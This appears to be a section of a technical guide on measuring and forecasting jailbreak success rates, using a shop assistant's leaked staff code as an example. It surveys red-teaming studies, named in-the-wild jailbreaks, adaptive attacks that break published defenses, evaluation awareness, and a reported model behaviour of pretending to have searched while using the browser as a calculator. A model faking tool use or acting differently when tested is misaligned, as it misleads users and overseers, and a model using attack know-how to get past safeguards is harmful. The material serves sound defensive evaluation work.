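SABER's formula implies a power law: on a graph with logarithmic axes, the share of unbroken requests falls in a straight line. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the line bends, and offers a model based on the physics of glass. Each request has its own barrier to failure, A, and each random alteration of its text adds another barrier, B, whose height varies by chance. The probability that one reply is harmful is

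p = e^(−A − B/T), up to a maximum of 1,

where T is the temperature setting. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary.

In this trap model, the logarithms of the requests' success probabilities roughly follow a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution, so repeated tries break the remaining requests faster. On the logarithmic graph, the share of unbroken requests falls more steeply as the number of tries grows, so the local exponent, which measures that steepness, rises instead of staying at α.

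Biroli tested this with 400 harmful requests and 10,000 randomly altered versions of each. For Qwen2.5 7B, under the stricter of two judges, the local exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 tries to 0.65 at 3,000. The trap model, fitted to only 100 alterations per request, gave 0.13 and 0.63 for the same numbers of tries.

Its forecasts for up to 10,000 tries were also more accurate than those from a Beta distribution. With the main judge, its forecasts of the share of unbroken requests were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both Qwen models, while the Beta forecasts were off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. Biroli appears to have used the fitted Beta distribution directly, not the version of SABER that starts from a measured ASR, so the comparison may understate SABER's accuracy.

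The results from Feng and colleagues fit this criticism. SABER's forecast for 1,000 tries was too low in nine of 12 cases and too high in two, as one would expect if the true curve bends downward. But the errors were mostly small, so the choice of model may not matter much for a tenfold extrapolation. On the smaller Qwen model, Biroli found the two methods equally accurate up to about 300 tries.

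Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a sharper bend. If an attack is strong enough to give even the safest request some minimum chance of failure, the share of unbroken requests eventually falls exponentially:

share unbroken ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

where μ is zero if some requests are almost perfectly safe. In their experiments, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent under attack, while the curve for a stronger GPT model stayed nearly straight.

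Biroli attributes this kind of bend to the limited number of requests in a test. Any finite set has one hardest request. Once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve shows only the chance that this one remains unbroken, which falls exponentially regardless of the wider population. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential bend came later in larger subsets, as expected from this explanation. But Biroli's attacks were random alterations, whereas Halder and colleagues used text optimized to break the model, so the result does not rule out a real minimum chance of success under stronger attacks.

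The four accounts predict different local exponents.

| Account | Assumption about the requests | Local exponent as tries increase |
|---|---|---|
| SABER | Success probabilities follow a Beta distribution | Settles at α |
| SABER with unbreakable requests | A share π has no chance of breaking | Falls toward zero |
| Trap model | Logarithms of the probabilities roughly follow a bell curve | Rises slowly, with log N |
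| Halder and colleagues, strong attack | Every request has some minimum chance of breaking | Rises quickly, with N |

To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would need to make thousands of independent tries on each of several hundred requests, then repeat the experiment with more requests. If the sharp bend moves to a higher number of tries as the set grows, the set's size is causing it, but if the bend stays in the same place, the minimum chance is probably real.

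Such a test also needs a very accurate judge. Biroli checked 500 replies by hand. On Qwen2.5 3B, only 14 percent of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79 percent of those flagged by the stricter judge. For the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 replies flagged by the main judge alone were harmful, so the end of that curve mostly measured the judge's mistakes. The trap model still forecast better than the Beta distribution with the stricter judge, which suggests that judging errors don't fully explain the disagreement over shape.

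The shop's judge has the same problem because its false alarms accumulate over repeated tries. A person should therefore check that the reply contains the real code before counting any role-play's first success.

None of this evidence covers the shop's kind of variants. Biroli tested noise added to the model's numerical representation of a prompt and random changes to the prompt's letters, on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but did not test rewordings by a language model. The trap model does not apply to attacks that refine a prompt step by step.

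### When the tail contains something new

The most serious errors come from prompts that the test never included. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied when the straight-line forecast by Jones and colleagues fails. They divide its error into three main parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ T + C − G.

T is random error, which with ten points tends to make the forecast slightly too high. C comes from curvature in the true tail and can make the forecast too high or too low. G appears when the most dangerous deployment prompt belongs to a rare kind missing from the test, and it always makes the forecast too low.

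They demonstrated the third problem with a game similar to the shop example. A small model was given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Most prompts came from four families of jailbreak templates, but 0.32 percent were much stronger attacks produced by an automated search. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The ten highest test scores therefore came from ordinary templates and gave no information about how well the strong attacks worked. Both sets came from the same distribution, which is the central assumption of Jones and colleagues. Meeting that assumption is not enough if the test set is too small to include every important kind of prompt.

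The forecast also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only about a third of cases, but one model wrote all their queries from one kind of instruction. Real users write a wider mix, so that fraction is a poor guide to how often forecasts for real traffic will be too low.

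A convenient substitute for p can also hide failures. In a harder version of the password game, a model with 4 billion parameters revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies. In 170 of these, the password appeared only after the first fragment of text, in a part of the reply that the risk score did not cover.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its rare failures easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. The method needs many prompts of the dangerous kind for training, so it doesn't help a company that rents a commercial model and has not yet seen the dangerous prompt. They tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

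The tester can at least check a forecast on the shop's own data by fitting the line or curve to a tenth of the role-plays, keeping all variants of a role-play together, and comparing the forecast with the results for the rest. If the match is poor, the tester has a good reason not to extrapolate. A good match supports the shape of the curve over that range but can't reveal a kind of prompt missing from all the data. The tester should also not extrapolate if attackers adapt to refusals, if the target system has changed since the test, or if the forecast probability is smaller than the judge's false positive rate.

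Based on the shop's Good–Turing estimate of 3 percent, about 300 of 10,000 new role-plays from the same generator would belong to kinds that the tester has never measured. If even one of those kinds gets the code 90 percent of the time, the true worst-query risk is at least 90 percent, even if the line through the ten highest scores gives 4.6 percent.

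## Matching the test set to real use

The shop has two leak rates for staff-training role-plays. Exact copies of the cashier prompt get the staff code 60 percent of the time, and role-plays drawn from the whole attack family get it 8.2 percent of the time. The number of leaks to expect depends on how often customers send each kind. Suppose that someone posts the cashier prompt on a forum in December. Of the customers who then try a staff-training role-play, 70 percent paste the posted text and 30 percent write their own version. The overall rate is a weighted sum like the earlier one for combinations of factors, but the weights are now shares of real use:

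R = Σ s(k) r(k),

where s(k) is the share of real attempts that belong to kind k, and r(k) is the failure rate for that kind. For the shop, this gives

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 8.2% = 44%.

That is more than five times the rate for the attack family, even though the assistant is the same. If such attempts make up 1 in 10,000 conversations, the shop can expect about 44 leaks per million conversations, or about 9 in a month with 200,000 conversations.

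A tester can choose the weights of a test distribution freely, but s(k) has to be estimated from what customers do, often from fewer examples than the tests use. A month with 200,000 conversations would contain only about 20 of these attempts. If 14 of the 20 are copies, the shop would forecast a share of 70 percent for January, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Each 10-point change in the share changes the overall rate by about 5 points, so this uncertainty alone gives the 44 percent a margin of about 10 points. The margins of the two leak rates together contribute about 7 points. Another month of logs would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than another thousand test prompts.

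### Oversampling the risky conversations

Few conversations contain an attempt to get the code, so a random sample of traffic contains almost only harmless questions. Suppose the shop wants to know how a new model would have handled November's 200,000 conversations. For simplicity, let each conversation be one question and one reply. The current assistant leaked the code in 10 of them, and the shop has time to check 2,000 new replies by hand. If the new model leaks as often, a random sample of 2,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing no leaks.

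Importance weighting solves this by drawing risky prompts more often than they occur and then counting each one for less. The estimate is

R ≈ (1/n) Σ y × s(x) / q(x),

where n is the number of prompts tested, y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, s(x) is the chance of drawing prompt x from real use, and q(x) is its chance in the test. Angell and colleagues made the same kind of correction for unusual replies to one prompt, while the shop needs it for unusual prompts.

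A keyword search finds 500 November conversations that mention a staff discount or a code. The tester runs the new model on all 500 and on 1,500 of the other 199,500. In the estimate, each of the 500 counts as one conversation and each of the 1,500 counts as 133. If the new model leaks the code in 10 of the 500 and none of the 1,500, the estimated leak rate is 10 in 200,000, or 0.005 percent.

This estimate depends heavily on the keyword search. One leak among the other 1,500 replies would count as 133, raising the estimate from 10 leaks to 143. Even if the tester finds none, the rule of three allows a leak rate of up to 0.2 percent in that group, or about 400 leaks. Requests with unusual spelling or in another language would end up in this group, which the tester has barely checked.

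Unequal weights also reduce the amount of information in a test. In an earlier example, attackers used the four most successful of 50 role-plays half the time. Those 50 are only as informative as about 15 equally weighted ones, according to the earlier formula for the effective number of ideas, with each role-play's weight as its share. The tester would have to widen the margin of error accordingly.

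If the tester doesn't know the real shares, the correction only replaces the test's proportions with a guess. And if the test never included some kind of prompt, q(x) is zero and there is no result to weight. The tester can still calculate limits on the overall success rate. Suppose 10 percent of real attempts use untested kinds of prompt, and the other 90 percent succeed 44 percent of the time. The overall rate is then between about 40 percent, if the untested kinds never work, and about 50 percent, if they always do. If half of real attempts use untested kinds, the range is 22 to 72 percent, which is too wide for most decisions.

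### Votes as a substitute for logs

Only the company that runs a system can count attempts in its logs. Outsiders have to infer each jailbreak's share of attempts from public data, such as its popularity. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used votes from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks in 2023 and voted on whether they worked. They reconstructed the daily votes for 76 jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of the site.

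The researchers assumed two types of user. Novices pick a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Experienced users follow trends, so they pick in proportion to how fast the net votes are rising. For each day between late February and late December 2023, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, and each draw had an equal chance of following either rule. This produced about 3,000 prompts whose mix changes as jailbreaks gain and lose popularity.

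Suppose the forum lists two prompts for getting the shop's code. The cashier prompt has 300 net votes and gains 2 a day, while a newer warehouse prompt has 100 and gains 18 a day. Novices would pick the cashier prompt 75 percent of the time, and experienced users 10 percent. If the warehouse prompt works 5 percent of the time, the leak rate is 46 percent for novices, 11 percent for experienced users and 28 percent for an even mix. The even mix is an assumption, and here it affects the result more than any measurement of the assistant.

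Piet and colleagues call their rule a "simplified model", and they had no usage logs to check it against. People may vote for a jailbreak once and use it a hundred times, or copy it without voting. The finished collection also can't show how common jailbreaks are, because its ratio of 3,900 jailbreaks to 19,650 harmless prompts comes from how the researchers assembled it.

The collection also leaves out jailbreaks like the shop's cashier prompt, which is a role-play with a single purpose. Piet and colleagues kept only single-message jailbreaks that work with any harmful request. They dropped 1,036 prompts from one source because most were long role-play stories written for a single purpose.

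The most useful finding for the shop is how quickly shares go out of date. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Weights from an old forum would become outdated in the same way, and these votes are now three years old.

### Counting jailbreaks in public conversations

Public collections of chatbot conversations record what people actually sent. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from April 2023 to April 2024. Many users had pasted jailbreaks word for word from the internet. The researchers counted how often the seven most prominent ones appeared and used IP addresses to estimate how many people had sent them.

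| Jailbreak | Uses | Users | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 61.8% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 15.8% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68.3% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 65.9% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 60.8% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38.4% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71.2% |

The average success rate is 55 percent if each jailbreak counts equally, 52 percent if weighted by number of uses, and 44 percent if weighted by number of users. Do Anything Now lowers the last figure because it had the most users and the lowest success rate. A company that wants to predict the number of harmful replies should weight by use. Weighting by users better describes what a typical person who tries a jailbreak will experience, because a few heavy users can dominate a count of uses. Narotica's users sent it about 18 times each, compared with about four times for Do Anything Now.

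For these success rates, a jailbreak counted as successful if either of two automatic toxicity filters flagged the reply. A leaked discount code would not count, since it isn't toxic.

How Zhao and colleagues collected the conversations also affects the shares. They offered free access without an account to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. Anonymity probably attracted people looking for forbidden content, and publication probably kept away people with private business. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05 percent of user messages in WildChat, about twice the 3.08 percent in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection. Nearly nine tenths of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual, so its mix of jailbreaks is weak evidence about people who want a discount.

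Public logs also don't give a reliable figure for the total share of jailbreaks. When Piet and colleagues took about 19,700 prompts from WildChat to use as harmless examples, they found 54 jailbreaks, or about 0.3 percent. This is a minimum, because they read only the prompts that drew a toxic reply from a small model. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) classified 110,229 of 2.2 million public conversations, or 5 percent, as successful or unsuccessful jailbreaks.

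The second figure is much higher partly because Creo and colleagues ignored both technique and intent. They counted a conversation as an unsuccessful jailbreak if only the user's side was toxic, and as a successful one if the reply was toxic too. They would therefore count an insult as an attempt but miss the polite cashier prompt. Their data also include conversations from hacking conventions, where people came to attack the models.

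*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyzes 100,000 WildChat conversations after excluding those labeled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable in the collection. This makes sense for a study of ordinary failures, but using the sample to estimate how common jailbreaks are would give a figure close to zero.

Surveys can reach people whose conversations are private. Going by the percentages in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), about a quarter of roughly 900 chatbot users had tried a jailbreak. Their reasons included testing the limits, entertainment and getting information that the chatbot had refused to give. This figure is a share of people, not conversations, so someone who tried once in two years counts as much as someone who tries every day.

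Whatever its source, the list of kinds should include the plain request. *Guarding the Guardrails* has a separate category for it because some participants in its red-teaming challenge succeeded without any technique.

### Replaying real conversations

A company with logs can avoid estimating shares altogether. If it takes a random sample of real conversations and has a new model write the next reply, each kind of prompt appears about as often as in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI. Deployment simulation, as they call it, has five steps:

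1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything in the conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for each kind, and use its rate in the simulation as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare.

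The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes users who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. An assistant like the shop's would probably use the API.

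Williams and colleagues studied ordinary misbehavior, not how often jailbreaks occur or succeed. Their judge sorted replies into 20 categories, such as hateful content, made-up facts and lying about the use of a tool, but did not record whether the user had tried to get around the model's safeguards. Hateful text therefore counted the same whether or not a jailbreak produced it, and failed jailbreaks were not counted. The results are evidence that replaying traffic can forecast rates of misbehavior. They don't show how well it would forecast the success of attackers, who change their prompts when a model refuses.

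### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts selected because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. For each new model, they used both methods to predict whether each of nine kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases (92 percent) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while the selected prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

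The difference comes from five cases, all of which favored the simulation. Three of these concerned extremism, for which the selected prompts had produced no failures with any of the models and so predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer. This is a weakness, because a test in which every model scores zero can't forecast a change, but it is narrower than the percentages suggest. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the selected prompts were right 9 times and the simulation 8 times.

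The simulation can also forecast the rates. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses before they looked at the outcomes. The first was that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming no change from the previous model. The results did not support this. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. A company can't know in advance which categories will change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

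The evidence is weak for the second hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast rates better than the selected prompts. The simulation won in 6 of 9 categories, and chance alone would produce an average advantage as large as the one observed about 5 percent of the time. Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation because they corrected two errors in the comparison figures after seeing the outcomes, although both corrections made the simulation look worse. The forecasts also include an improvement to the method that the researchers made after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the outcomes.

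The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003 percent of replies, and a search of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found none. In one earlier case, the search method was applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1 and would have revealed "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. That behavior was fairly common, so the case is weak evidence about how many rarer ones the method would miss.

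Calculator hacking also had the worst forecast. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that the rate would stay at the previous model's 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let r(A→B) be the rate when model A replies to conversations from model B, and r(A) the real rate for model A. The forecast error then splits into two parts:

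r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket is the error from using the previous model's conversations, and the second is the error from a simulation that differs from the real product. Most of the largest errors came from the second. With a perfect copy of the real product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

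Tool use is harder to reproduce because a model that edits files or sends requests needs something to respond to it, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code, and records of past tool responses. If the shop's assistant looks up orders, a replay would need a similar simulation of the order system.

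Random replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest importance weighting as a future remedy, but it would need a way to recognize risky conversations. Neither approach helps if the new model has abilities that nobody tried to exploit in the old conversations.

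OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red teaming, not a replacement. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) likewise treats deployment simulation and adversarial auditing as separate topics.

### Whether the model recognizes a test

Test prompts can differ from real ones in a way that no weighting corrects, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can change how the model behaves. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation, checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test, and looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or score the model.

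| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The simulated conversations were much closer to real ones on all three measures. The traditional tests included coding, mathematics and deception tests, and the classifier usually recognized them by obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A model that can spot a test when asked does not necessarily think about it unprompted. On mathematics problems, for example, the classifier was right 99.9 percent of the time, but the model's own reasoning showed metagaming in only 1.5 percent of cases.

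In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. These results run opposite to the usual worry that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, which would make a measured failure rate too low.

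Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the true purpose of the test substantially changed their success rate, and telling them a false purpose changed it in the opposite direction. A tester therefore can't assume that a model always looks safer when it recognizes a test, or correct for this recognition by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate.

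Nobody has measured this effect for the shop's kind of jailbreak. Each of the tester's role-plays arrives as the first message of a new conversation, while a real customer might first ask about a delivery. The tester could add a role-play to the end of real customer conversations and compare the leak rate with the rate when the same role-plays are sent alone. The difference may be small. In real traffic, the conversations the classifier mislabeled as tests came largely from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork, and a customer who attacks the assistant probably looks like a tester too.

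### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could take their place. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real use. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

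*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to predict whether a new model will fail twice as often. The forecasts approximately predicted the rate of GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, even though the old conversations came from models that did not do this.

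The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories, such as lying about tools, that are most closely tied to tool use and long tasks. WildChat has few conversations that involve either. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, so most of the information was in the replies and tool calls. However, forecasts of whether a model would hide its uncertainty became about three times worse.

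WildChat may be better for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behavior in the replies of 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (correlation 0.97). The researchers are unsure why. Both methods may mostly measure how well a model handles ordinary requests, in which case their agreement would be little evidence of how well models resist determined attackers.

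The shop can't estimate its leak rate from WildChat, because the conversations do not take place in a shop and nobody in them is trying to get its staff code. Adding the shop's system prompt to each conversation would reproduce the target system, but the messages would still not come from the shop's users.

### Using the shop's own conversations

The shop's logs are small, but they come from the right customers. Before using them to test a new model, the tester should replay them with the current one, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. In November the current assistant leaked the code 10 times, all in conversations that mention a staff discount or a code. If the tester has it answer each of those 500 conversations five more times, it should leak the code about 50 times. If it leaks only 15 times, chance is unlikely to be the reason. The replay probably differs from the real assistant,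 perhaps because the tester left out the customer's earlier messages or used a different temperature. The tester should find that difference before trusting a forecast for the new model.

To set the weights, the tester reads the 500 conversations and sorts the attempts into copies of known jailbreaks, new role-plays, plain requests and anything else. The tester also reads a random sample of the other conversations to check whether the search is missing many attempts. The count is repeated every month because a single forum post can change the shares. If copies of the cashier prompt rise from 70 to 90 percent of staff-training attempts, the leak rate across all staff-training attempts rises from 44 to 55 percent. If the number of attempts also doubles, leaks rise from about 44 to about 110 per million conversations, even though the assistant responds to each prompt as before.

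## Why the measured rate can still mislead about risk

A fair sample of prompts, realistic weights and a corrected judge give the shop a sound leak rate for one set of attempts against one version of the assistant. The risk also depends on what attackers do after a refusal, how they react to repairs, and what they can do with the code once they have it. Some of these factors make the measured rate too low as a guide to risk, and others make it too high.

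### Attackers who respond to refusals

A fixed test set tends to understate an adaptive attacker's chance of success. The attacker drops prompts that fail and refines the ones that work, while the test prompts stay the same whether or not the assistant refuses them.

Dropping failures can raise the rate sharply even if nobody invents anything new. Suppose customers post every successful role-play on a forum, and each new customer picks one at random from the posts. The share of attempts that use role-play k then changes from s(k) to

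s′(k) = s(k) r(k) / R,

where r(k) is the success rate of that role-play and R is the current overall rate. In the shop's test of 50 role-plays, by the judge's uncorrected verdicts, the overall rate would rise from 12 to 41 percent in one round and to 45 percent in the next. The 30 role-plays that never worked would disappear from use after the first round.

Experiments with attackers who also refine their prompts have found larger gaps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. For one defense, the success rate rose from 2 percent on a standard fixed test to 96 percent with adapted attacks. The study also included a contest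 in which over 500 participants collectively broke every scenario, though that is little evidence of one person's chance of success.

Later tests show a gap in the same direction, but its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50 percent under adaptive attacks for defenses that had low rates under fixed ones. The adaptive attacks ran only on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the gap is probably wider than it would be across all cases.

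*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) offers a closer comparison, using the same 300 harmful requests and the same judge for a fixed test and an adaptive one. The fixed test used one prompt from a public benchmark for each request. In the adaptive test, another language model had up to ten attempts at each request and could read the replies. The table gives the share of requests for which the jailbreak succeeded.

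| Defense | Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder of the safety rules | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| User's message marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus a check of the reply | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the fixed test showed no clear difference between the reminder and the marking. Under repeated attack, the marking failed about twice as often as the reminder, so a company relying on the fixed test could easily have picked the weaker one.

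Most of the rise on Qwen came from retrying rather than from reading the replies. On a sample of 100 requests, Bayoumi and colleagues ran a second attacker that learned only that each attempt had failed. On the undefended model, it succeeded on 70 requests, while the attacker that read the replies succeeded on 72. Under the strongest defense, the counts were 41 and 48. Neither difference is statistically significant, although a sample of 100 could miss a modest effect. The attacker was a small model, and a stronger one might learn more from a refusal.

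In the shop's case, the tester can estimate much of the effect of repeated tries without an adaptive test. They can draw several role-plays per simulated attacker from the existing distribution and count how many attackers succeed at least once.

Stronger models also show a gap between fixed disguises and attacks that search for a working prompt. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises worked in 0.17 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent against Fable 5. An attack that searched for a working prompt succeeded on 8.5 percent of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent against Fable 5.

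Those figures have different denominators because Franco counted each of the six fixed disguises tried on a request as a separate attempt. Even if every success with a fixed disguise had come on a different request, the fixed disguises would have worked on only 1.0 percent of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent on Fable 5.

### What a fixed test still measures

Many people who attack a chatbot don't adapt their attacks. They paste a jailbreak from the internet, as many WildChat users did, and some give up when it fails. A fixed distribution with realistic weights describes these attacks well. Nasr and colleagues accept that the filters they defeated can still block unsophisticated attacks.

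Their own success rates come from tests that assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because the goal was to find out whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was. A 96 percent success rate under those conditions is strong evidence against a claim that the defense is secure, but it doesn't mean that 96 percent of next month's attacks will succeed.

An adaptive attack result therefore needs a stated effort budget. Against the same assistant, an attacker who draws new role-plays at random from the shop's attack family has an 8.2 percent chance of getting the code in one try, 23 percent in three tries and 57 percent in ten. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also calls for relating attack performance to the resources used.

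Along with the number of tries, the tester should state what the attacker sees after each try, what the attacker knows about the defenses, and which person or model plays the attacker. Bayoumi and colleagues allowed ten attempts per request, which took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card. They treat their rates as lower bounds because a more determined attacker could keep trying.

Changing the attacker can make models harder to compare. Franco later tested Fable 5.1, which did worse than both earlier models on the two attacks that all three faced. Its rate was 8.2 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for Opus 4.8 and 2.7 percent for Fable 5. But a newer attacker model ran the attacks on Fable 5.1, so some of the difference may come from the attacker.

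Studies also count effort in different units. Franco reports that successes usually came within one or two refinement steps, while Bayoumi and colleagues found that most of the rise came after the first attempt. These findings need not conflict, because one of Franco's steps can include several prompts.

### After the shop blocks the prompt

A repair can make the old rate too high or a new one too low, depending on how attackers react. Suppose the shop blocks the exact text of the cashier prompt in December, when 70 percent of staff-training attempts are copies of it. If customers don't react, the copies all fail and only the other role-plays can succeed, so the overall rate falls from 44 percent to

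0.3 × 8.2% = 2.5%.

If the customers who used to paste the prompt write their own role-plays instead, the rate is 8.2 percent. They might also change a few words of the posted prompt, which is enough to get past an exact-text filter. If their rewordings work as often as the tester's did, 35 percent of the time, the rate is

0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 8.2% = 27%.

In all three cases, a retest with the original prompt would show no leaks. To find out which case applies, the tester has to draw new rewordings and reread the customer logs after the repair.

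A broader filter would stop more rewordings, but it would usually block more harmless requests too. The filter that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5 flags more harmless requests during routine coding. On harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the strongest defense tested by Bayoumi and colleagues raised wrongful refusals from 9.6 to 19.6 percent for Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 percent for Llama. Ordinary traffic would produce far fewer wrongful refusals, but the attack success rate doesn't count them at all.

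The requests a filter misses can account for most of the remaining failures. Bayoumi and colleagues first built a version that applied its defenses only to prompts a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73 percent of the successful attacks.

Filters also become less effective as jailbreaks change. Piet and colleagues found that their fixed detector missed more jailbreaks as the months passed. Retraining it weekly on its own labels kept the miss rate at 0.3 percent, compared with 4 percent without retraining, with one false alarm allowed per 1,000 harmless prompts in both cases. The study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so a filter would probably become outdated sooner if attackers were specifically trying to get past it.

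### Test sets that developers have seen

A published test set becomes a worse measure of risk once developers train on it. The model learns to refuse those prompts, and the measured rate falls even if other prompts from the same attack family work as well as before. Suppose the shop publishes its 1,000 rewordings and the model's developer adds them to its training data. The leak rate on the published rewordings might fall from 35 to 1 percent while the rate on new ones falls only to 30 percent.

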